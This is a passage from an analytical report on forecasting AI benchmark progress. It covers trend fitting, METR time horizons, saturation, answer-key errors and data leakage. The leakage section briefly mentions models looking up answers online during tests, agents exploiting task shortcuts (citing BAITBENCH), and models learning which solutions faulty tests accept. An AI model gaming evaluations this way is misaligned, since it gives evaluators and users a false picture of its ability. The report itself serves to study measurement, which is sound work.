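| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already almost five points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

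Fitting a single line through both groups includes this jump in the yearly rate. That may be why Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from December 2025, gave 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, faster than the rate for either group. But its 90% interval runs from 13 to 18, so the difference from 14 could be noise.

The slower rate depends heavily on its first year. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year apart and have almost the same ECI. The index rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the last record-holder without reasoning, but by about 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Progress may therefore have sped up before the first reasoning models appeared, and starting the series at Claude 3 Opus would make the difference between the two groups much smaller.

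The reasoning line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-holder at that date is 166 to 176. On 13 August 2026 the line is at 164.5, 2 points above the highest score in the data by then, Claude Fable 5's 162.5. At 14 points a year, the line rises that much in about seven weeks, which could easily be an ordinary gap between releases.

### Testing for acceleration

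Ho and colleagues searched their data for the date that best divides the frontier into a slower and a faster period. They found that the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. This is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. In simulated data where the rate really doubled, their procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Such a search often finds a dividing date in a steady but noisy series, so this result needs support from other evidence.

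The April 2026 study by Epoch AI provides some. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index works on individual questions, so it can account for their different difficulties. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of the four versions of the frontier described in the section on data. In the formulas, t is time in years:

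| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models bring a jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a bend | The rate changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate grows ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate grows by a constant amount |
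| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The rate grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at date t₀ |

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the earliest data, predicted all the later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. It then removed single observations, or blocks of days in the daily series, to see whether a different curve would perform best. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks joined the group of best fits. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

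Across the three measures that showed acceleration, the reasoning split did best. It implies a jump in performance followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters for longer forecasts because two curves can be almost equally accurate over six months and still be far apart three years later, especially if one is hyperbolic.

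WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line fit best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that accelerated emphasise programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, so the faster rate may not apply to benchmarks that need human judgement.

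There are two more reasons for caution about the winning curve. Nobody could have fitted it before reasoning models existed, so its success doesn't show that a forecaster in early 2024 would have predicted the change. Also, only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can represent a slowdown, so the study is a good test of whether progress sped up but a poor test of whether it has begun to level off gradually.

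### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the limits of a percentage scale by measuring task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its horizon is one hour, however quickly the model works. To estimate the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of each task's difficulty.

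This scale agrees fairly well with the Rosetta Stone scale. For models on both, Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with ability (R² = 0.85). A gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates that show how much the rate depends on the window:

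| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

All three rates in the last column are for the same frontier at the same date. The first row for the new tasks still uses old estimates for pre-2023 models, because METR did not retest those models.

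The measured rate also depends on which tasks are in the test. METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones made measured progress since 2023 faster, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is an improvement but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

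The doubling times can be turned into forecasts for a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. The latest record-holder in METR's table was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Forty hours is 7.5 times as long, which takes log₂ 7.5, or 2.91, doublings:

| Data since | Days to 40 hours | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 571 | June 2027 |
| 2023 | 380 | December 2026 |
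| 2024 | 258 | August 2026 |

The first and last forecast dates are ten months apart, although both forecasts start from the same model, Opus 4.5. METR's interval for that model runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and moving the starting value from one end to the other shifts even the fastest forecast by about six months.

In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in its statistical model. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. In a series with eight doublings over two years, that lengthens the doubling time by only three or four days. The correction therefore affects the rate much less than the choice of window does. It would make the three forecasts one to two months later.

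A bigger difficulty was that METR was running out of hard tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks available, there is little evidence of where its limit is. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, had already warned that many people overstate its precision.

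In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out in September, so the August forecast was the closest of the three. Applying the full 20% March correction moves that forecast to early September. This match probably overstates the method's accuracy, because "about a working week" is a loose figure and the update changed the tasks again.

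A doubling every 3.6 months is one every 110 days, which falls between the January figures for data since 2023 and for data since 2024. Faisal says the original chart shows a doubling about every four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. A doubling time is easy to misread in this way when it is quoted without the period it covers.

The update also included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This fits Epoch AI's doubt about whether the acceleration extends beyond work that software can check.

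In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI data that the length of real research tasks AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a serious objection to using METR's time horizon to forecast the automation of research, but a weaker one to using it to forecast benchmark scores, because benchmarks mostly consist of the same kind of tidy, checkable tasks as METR's.

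### A longer and steadier series

Measured across the whole of machine learning, progress looks more regular. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined the best results on 8,858 pairs of task and dataset from the database Papers With Code, ranging from image recognition and translation to Atari games. They built their index much like a stock-market index:

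1. For every new record, calculate the relative improvement over the old one. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.
2. Average the day's improvements, with more weight on benchmarks that have more results.
3. Multiply the average by the number of benchmarks with a new record, divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year.
4. Compound this growth from day to day.

The index grew at a roughly constant rate of 26% to 32% a year, doubling every two and a half to three years. The annual numbers of AI papers and patents also doubled, but only about every ten years, over a much longer period.

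This does not contradict the evidence of acceleration since 2024. Douglas and Verstyuk retrieved their data in November 2024, when the first reasoning models were about two months old, and they note that the index had grown faster in recent years. The index also uses a different unit, in which a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a gain of only 5.6% although it halves the failures. Late progress on an old benchmark therefore barely raises the index. New benchmarks keep it growing, so its pace also depends on how many benchmarks researchers create. This makes the index better evidence that AI research as a whole has progressed steadily than that the best score on any one benchmark will rise steadily.

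In Douglas and Verstyuk's economic model, output grows with the 0.2 power of computing capacity, so if the number of researchers stayed the same, doubling capacity every two years would double output only every ten. They suggest that recent growth may have been faster because AI has taken a growing share of all computing. The revenue of the chip company Nvidia, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. AI's share can't exceed 100%, so if this explanation is right, part of the recent rate is temporary.

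### What happens when a method averages old and new rates?

TFDEA assumes that the average of past rates will continue. If the rate has changed, that average mixes the old pace with the new one. Suppose an index rose by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more, with a new record at the end of each year. The TFDEA calculation, carried out in points instead of factors, gives one rate for each surpassed record:

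| Record set | Gain since then | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 40 points | 10.0 |
| 3 years ago | 34 points | 11.3 |
| 2 years ago | 28 points | 14.0 |
| 1 year ago | 14 points | 14.0 |

The TFDEA average is 12.3 points a year, while a straight line fitted to all five records gives 10. The TFDEA average adapts faster because it gives recent progress more weight, but it still lags. It was 10.9 one year after the change and is still too low after two. When progress slows, the same lag makes forecast dates too early, as happened with flat-panel displays after 2007.

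A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. If records arrive evenly and scatter equally around a straight line, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many records over half the time. METR's January table gives confidence intervals for the doubling times since 2019 and 2023 but not for the one since 2024, which is based on the least data.

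How much this matters depends on what is being forecast. Take the benchmark with a slope of 4 and a current record of 50%, and apply the Rosetta Stone rates from three windows:

| Data since | Units a year | Score after one year | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.42 | 84% | 1.8 years |
| 2023 | 0.55 | 90% | 1.3 years |
| April 2024 | 0.689 | 94% | 1.1 years |

The fastest rate is 64% higher than the slowest, but the forecasts of next year's score differ by only ten points because the S-curve is already flattening. The forecast dates for reaching 95% differ by about eight months. The choice of window is a moderate source of error when forecasting next year's score on a benchmark like this, but it can be the main source when forecasting a date or using a scale without a ceiling, such as METR's.

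A forecaster can't choose a window from the data alone, because the most recent records are both the most relevant and the fewest. Reasoning models changed how developers train and run their systems, which is a better reason to start a window in late 2024 than a bend in the graph. Without a known cause like this, a forecaster is safer calculating the forecast with both a long and a short window and reporting both results.

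## How does benchmark saturation distort the frontier and the rate?

A measured rate can also change because the best models now get few of a test's questions wrong. The models may be improving as fast as before while their scores barely rise.

### Steady progress on an S-curve

Suppose the log-odds of the record score rise by k every year. The score s, written as a share between 0 and 1, then rises at a yearly rate of

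k × s × (1 − s)

With k = 2, that is 50 points a year when the record is at 50%, 18 points at 90% and about 4 points at 98%. These are speeds at a single moment. Over whole years, the same steady progress gives these records:

| Year | Record | Gain in points | Growth factor | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | | | |
| 1 | 11.9% | 10.1 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 38.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
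| 3 | 88.1% | 38.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.6 | 1.02 | 2 |

A rate taken from the middle of the curve gives forecasts that are too high. In year 3, a forecaster who adds another 38 points predicts a score of 126%. TFDEA does no better on these scores. Its three rates in year 3 are 3.66, 2.72 and 1.76, with a mean of 2.71, so it predicts that the record will reach 98% in less than six weeks, although on this curve it takes more than eleven months.

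Near the top of the scale, score gains instead understate progress. In year 5, the share of failures fell by a factor of about seven, as it had the year before, even though the score gain was 96% smaller than in year 3.

Real scores show how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of slowdown apart. Kaliaperumal lists three records on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam: 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. The yearly rate before and after GPT-4 depends on the scale and on the highest score that a perfect model could get:

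| Scale | 2020 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100% | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 94% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 93% | 0.95 | 1.01 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slowed by a factor of almost five. In log-odds it slowed by a little over half, or not at all if faulty questions cap the score at 93%. Three scores are too few to tell which of these is right, but whether progress on an old benchmark appears to slow depends partly on the ceiling we assume.

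### The opposite error near zero

At the bottom of the curve, extrapolating a straight line in percentage points underestimates progress. In year 1 of the example, the record has just risen by 10 points, so the line gives 22% for year 2, but the actual record is 50%. A constant growth factor gives 79%, which is too high.

Scores of exactly zero are worse, because they have neither log-odds nor an output factor. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two problems), and the other four scored zero.

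A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each result, which puts Astra 1.6 log-odds ahead of the others. Adding a tenth of each instead puts it 3.1 ahead. The choice between a half and a tenth is arbitrary, but at k = 2 it changes Astra's lead from ten months of progress to eighteen.

Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that improves from 30% to 40% has gone from 5 to 15 points above that floor, out of a possible 75. Measured on this 75-point range, the gain in log-odds is 1.25, almost three times the 0.44 calculated from the raw scores. A series that starts near the guessing level will therefore understate early progress unless the forecaster subtracts the floor.

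### The worked example in odds

The TFDEA example used records of 40%, 60% and 72% in years 0, 1 and 2, and it dated a score of 90% to year 2.93. The same calculation works on the odds of success:

| Score | Odds | φ in year 2 | Years elapsed | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.86 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 72% | 2.57 | 1 | | none |

The mean rate is 1.84. A score of 90% has odds of 9, which is 3.5 times the current record's odds. The wait is ln 3.5 / ln 1.84, or about 2.06 years, so the forecast moves from year 2.93 to year 4.06. The calculation also no longer gives a date for the impossible score of 110%, because its odds would be 110/(−10), which is negative and has no logarithm.

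This version assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model gets 95%, unless it happens to repeat the wrong answers. The forecaster can allow for this by replacing the odds with s/(L − s), where L is the highest attainable score:

| Scale | Mean γ | Year of 90% | Year of 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.27 | 2.93 | 3.11 |
| Odds, ceiling of 100% | 1.84 | 4.06 | 4.97 |
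| Odds, ceiling of 95% | 1.95 | 4.62 | 7.09 |
| Odds, ceiling of 92% | 2.04 | 5.54 | never |

A 95% ceiling delays the forecast date for a 90% score by almost seven months and for a 94% score by more than two years. The three past scores are compatible with every row because none is close to any of the ceilings. Uncertainty about answer keys makes little difference for a target in the middle of the scale, but near the top it can matter more than everything else in the calculation.

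### Frontier efficiency when everyone is near the top

As a benchmark saturates, the efficiencies of all the leading models approach 1. When the record is 98%, a model that scores 95% has an efficiency of 0.97, so it looks almost as good as the leader even though it fails two and a half times as often.

Saturation also lowers the highest rate of improvement a benchmark can show. No later model can beat a 97% score by a factor of more than 1.03 (100/97). On a test with 100 questions, only three higher scores are possible. If the record rises by one question in a year, γ is 1.010, and if it rises by two, γ is 1.021. The second rate halves the forecast time to any target, so a single lucky answer can cut a forecast from ten years to five.

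Luck matters more on small tests, whatever the score level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight different problems. A rival model that solved seven would have taken the record from either run without necessarily being better.

Using several benchmarks in one DEA calculation makes the problem worse if one of them is saturated. An invented example shows why:

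| | Saturated test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Record-holder, year 0 | 97% | 30% |
| Record-holder, year 1 | 98% | 60% |
| Target | 99% | 90% |

The output factor φ has to apply to every output at once. The newer model doubles the old one's score on the hard test but only raises the saturated score from 97% to 98%, so φ is 98/97 and γ is 1.010. The distance to the target depends on the hard test, where the newer model achieves only two-thirds of the target 90%. TFDEA therefore divides a large lead by a tiny rate and forecasts a wait of about 40 years. On the hard test alone, scores double every year and the wait is seven months. Forecasters should remove saturated benchmarks before they estimate anything.

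### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen from those in 61 documents from leading developers and other widely cited ones. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically tied but still far from the highest score that seems attainable. The distinction matters for forecasting because scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again.

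Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index of 1 means the five models are tied. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

The exact share of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on how the formula defines the standard error. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a test with 400 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%, this gives an index of 0.86, which is high. The ordinary standard error would give 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary standard error for all their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the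 same one of their five classes. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. On the 68 open conjectures, the best score is 3% and the fifth best is zero, yet the index would be 0.78, which counts as "high saturation". Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high at low scores. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the index and adds seven writing benchmarks, considers it alongside the best score, and a forecaster should probably do the same.

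Older benchmarks were modestly more likely to be saturated, at 55% of those over five years old compared with 43% of those under two. The trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age was among the most consistent factors in a joint analysis. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on standard errors, which are smaller for larger tests. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

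Other definitions of saturation give very different counts. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, and finds that nearly all those released before 2025 had passed that point. On the S-curve with k = 2, the record is still rising at 32 points a year when it reaches 80%. Passing 80% is a useful warning that a straight-line forecast will soon fail, but many benchmarks above that score can still distinguish between the best models.

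### A leaderboard that stopped separating models, briefly

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, May 2026) proposed a simple signal for when to move to another test. The study collected scores for 34 models that 10 developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. Every model had scores on both SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science. Most of the scores came from the developers.

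The saturation ratio is the spread of the top five scores on the older test divided by the spread on the newer one. Amin treats a ratio below 0.2 as a sign that the older test no longer separates the leaders. He reports a spread of 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 on GPQA Diamond, which gives a ratio of 0.14.

The definition requires the top five models on each test, but the 9.1 points appear to be the GPQA spread among models that lead on SWE-bench. The top five GPQA scores in the paper's table have a spread of only 3.0 to 5.9 points, depending on which models are counted. That gives a ratio of about 0.22 to 0.30, which is above the threshold.

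The tie also ended quickly. The five best SWE-bench scores were around 80% in March, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April, widening the spread to 7.0 points. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the March tie looks more like stagnation than saturation. A forecaster who took it for a ceiling would have predicted too little progress.

Amin made seven predictions, three of them due by December 2026, so they are still open in early October:

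- The spread of the top five on SWE-bench Verified will be under 2 points while the spread on GPQA Diamond exceeds 5. A SWE-bench spread above 5 points counts as a failure.
- Scores on GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a test of following instructions, will have a correlation above 0.6 across at least eight leading models.
- Across at least ten leading models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, will correlate more strongly with GPQA Diamond than with SWE-bench Verified.

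The first prediction isn't on course to pass. Kaliaperumal lists independent SWE-bench scores of 97.0%, 96.2%, 95.0% and 93.4% for four models from July, and reconstructs a score of 92.9% for a fifth. These five scores span 4.1 points, which is neither a pass nor a failure under the stated rules. The other half looks doubtful too, because by April the five best GPQA scores in Amin's table were within 2.4 points of each other.

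In log-odds, the top five scores in March spanned 0.08, and the four best in July spanned 0.83, ten times as much. The test had far less room left in July, but the leading models were further apart. A spread in points can't distinguish these situations, so the saturation ratio is a weak basis for dropping a test from a forecast.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and it went from nearly impossible to saturated in about 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. These are some of the later scores:

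| Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The test changed several times over this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026 Epoch corrected a faulty problem and a fault in the grader, and adjusted the affected scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported the 31% record that same month, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported the 38% record.

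FrontierMath's answer keys turned out to contain far more errors than expected. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the corrected version to 12 June 2026 and puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so scores normally refer to the other 41.

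If all 19 faulty problems had blocked a correct answer, no model could have scored above 62% on the original set. That is the worst case, because some of the errors may have been harmless. A forecaster who assumed a 100% ceiling would have placed GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38%, below the middle of the curve, when it may already have been well past it.

The correction also means that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Efficiencies calculated within either version should therefore be fairly reliable, but a rate calculated across both combines improvements in the models with corrections to the answer keys.

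GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 original private problems. If it had also solved all 12 corrected problems and lost none of its 18 to removal, it would have scored 30 of 41, or 73%. The correction therefore accounts for at most 1.5 of the 4.2 difference in log-odds between its score and Astra's, so most of the rise came from the models or from how testers ran them.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives Astra's score as 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. On 12 September, 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. This means that some AI system has solved each problem at least once, which isn't the same as scoring 100% in a single run. A forecaster who records it as 100% would put an infinite value on the log-odds scale.

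Corrections to a benchmark can also change what a forecast is about. In one snapshot of the prediction market Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. The market's rules allow an updated problem set if its difficulty is comparable. Whoever settles the market has to decide whether a set with 19 faulty problems fixed or removed meets that condition, which traders could not have predicted by extrapolating past scores.

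### Broken tasks and replaced tests

SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, shows that the share of faulty tasks doesn't directly determine the highest attainable score. OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which suggests a maximum of about 70%, but Kaliaperumal lists a score of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, ahead of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

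If both figures refer to the same tasks, Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. That is possible because some faulty tests accept wrong solutions, which raises scores, while others reject correct ones, which lowers the ceiling. A model may also have learned which solutions a faulty test accepts. With a ceiling of 70%, Sol would appear near the limit and Fable 5 would have no valid odds.

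When a benchmark saturates, its makers often replace it, and the record score falls back towards zero. In May, Amin named the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 as one of three candidates for the next test to separate the best models. By then ARC Prize had launched its successor, ARC-AGI-3, on which the best score at launch was 0.50%. On the S-curve with k = 2, Astra's score of 62.7% on the Standard harness would be rising at 47 points a year, and its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness at 0.2 points a year. The choice of harness therefore determines whether the same model, on the same puzzles, scores in the most informative part of the scale or too close to the ceiling to measure further progress.

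### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, which removes the impossible scores and the false slowdown. This assumes that the ceiling is 100% and that progress is steady on the log-odds scale. It also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%, since the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n × s × (1 − s)) for a score s on n questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 98%. If the log-odds rise by 2 a year, those errors equal about five weeks and four months of progress, respectively. A fitted line should therefore give less weight to records near 0% or 100%. TFDEA's simple average of rates does not do this.

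Another approach is to restrict the data to scores between, say, 10% and 90%, where the choice of scale and ceiling matters least. At k = 2, the record crosses that range in 2.2 years. On a faster benchmark such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a forecaster may get only a handful of records before the record passes 90%.

Estimating the ceiling works better for targets near the top, but only if the estimate is good. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that the earlier estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was 7% to 10%, far below what the review found, which would put the ceiling too high. A ceiling set too low also distorts the forecast. If the assumed ceiling is 98.5% and the true one is 100%, a model that scores 98% has log-odds of 5.3 instead of 3.9, and progress near the top looks much faster than it is. It is safer to repeat the forecast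 with several plausible ceilings and report the range of dates.

A harder test gives scores room to rise again, but its results don't automatically continue the old series. Linking the two series requires several models with informative scores on both tests, and it assumes that the tests measure the same ability. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't yet meet the first condition. Only Astra scores above zero on it, and Astra is at the ceiling of Tier 4, so we can't estimate how points on one test convert to points on the other. The new test's ceiling is also unknown, because Astra solved only two of the 68 conjectures and some of the others may stay out of reach for every system.

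Older comparisons often used human performance to put different tests on one graph. In 2023, Kiela and colleagues at Contextual AI set each benchmark's best initial score at −1 and the human score at 0, then plotted later results on that scale. The distances are still in percentage points, so the S-curve remains, and a model that matches the human score may still have plenty of room to improve.

A joint scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the overlap among many benchmarks, so it can keep tracking progress after models saturate any one of them. It still needs some tests that the newest models haven't saturated. Its formula also sets the maximum score at 100%, so a model stuck at 95% because of wrong answer keys looks slightly less able than it is.

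A model's overall ECI can hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering, so the choice of frontier model also depends on the field. For a mathematics or programming benchmark, the index for that field is a better starting point than the overall one if enough unsaturated tests remain to estimate it.

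## How does data leakage distort the frontier and the rate?

Data leakage usually exaggerates progress, unlike saturation, which hides it. The size of the error depends on how leakage inflates scores and which models it affects.

### Four routes to an inflated score

The most familiar form of data leakage is test items in the training data. Developers collect text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate, and commonly filter out passages that share long strings of words with a test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites research on the limits of these filters, which can miss paraphrased questions and training sets derived from a benchmark.

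Developers can also train on material that resembles the test without copying it. They may add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training text, or select text that is similar to the test. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top 10%, and by default keeps the 10% of the whole collection that the classifier scores highest.

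Developers can tune a model to a public leaderboard without using special training text. They test many versions on the same questions and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes help only on these questions, so information about the test reaches the model through the developers' choices.

A model with internet access may also look up answers during the test. Every SWE-bench task comes from a software problem that programmers have already solved in public, so the model may find the original fix online. Testers can block the network or check the logs afterwards, but readers can't tell from a published score whether they did.

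Training on test items and looking up answers count as leakage in the strict sense. Imitating the test and tuning against it do not, although *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of one test set among the mechanisms of contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) considers it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, for developers to use their knowledge of a test during training. Selective reporting is not leakage either, because it only affects which scores are published.

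It makes sense to leave these gains in a forecast of published scores if developers will keep making them, but a forecast of ability has to exclude them.

### Why a single record matters so much

Suppose ten models each have a true score of 70%, and leakage adds 6 points to one of them. The average of the ten rises by 0.6 points, but the record rises by 6. The other nine models' efficiency drops from 1 to 70/76, or about 0.92, even though their scores haven't changed.

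Inflated scores are also more common among record-holders than among models in general, because inflation makes a model more likely to set a record. According to *BAITBENCH*, in 2012 Kaufman and colleagues documented leakage in winning competition entries.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that the Llama 3.2 1B adaptation with "Benchmaxx" in its name, which had the unexplained result on MATH Level 5, scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH. The next best adaptation scored 36%, so its efficiency is only 0.43 on a frontier drawn through the highest scores. One such model barely moves a frontier drawn at the 98th percentile, but that frontier offers much less protection once leakage affects more than about 2% of the models.

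The worked example with records of 40%, 60% and 72% shows what happens to a forecast. If leakage added 6 points to the last score, the true record was 66%:

| | Last score 72% | Last score 66% |
|---|---|---|
| γ from the 40% model | 1.342 | 1.285 |
| γ from the 60% model | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean γ | 1.271 | 1.192 |
| φ of the 90% target | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| Forecast for 90% | year 2.93 | year 3.76 |

The six points bring the forecast forward by ten months. About four of those months come from the shorter distance to the target, and the other six come from the increase in the frontier's apparent rate of improvement. When the forecast uses odds instead of scores, correcting for the same six points moves it from year 4.06 to year 5.78, about 21 months later.

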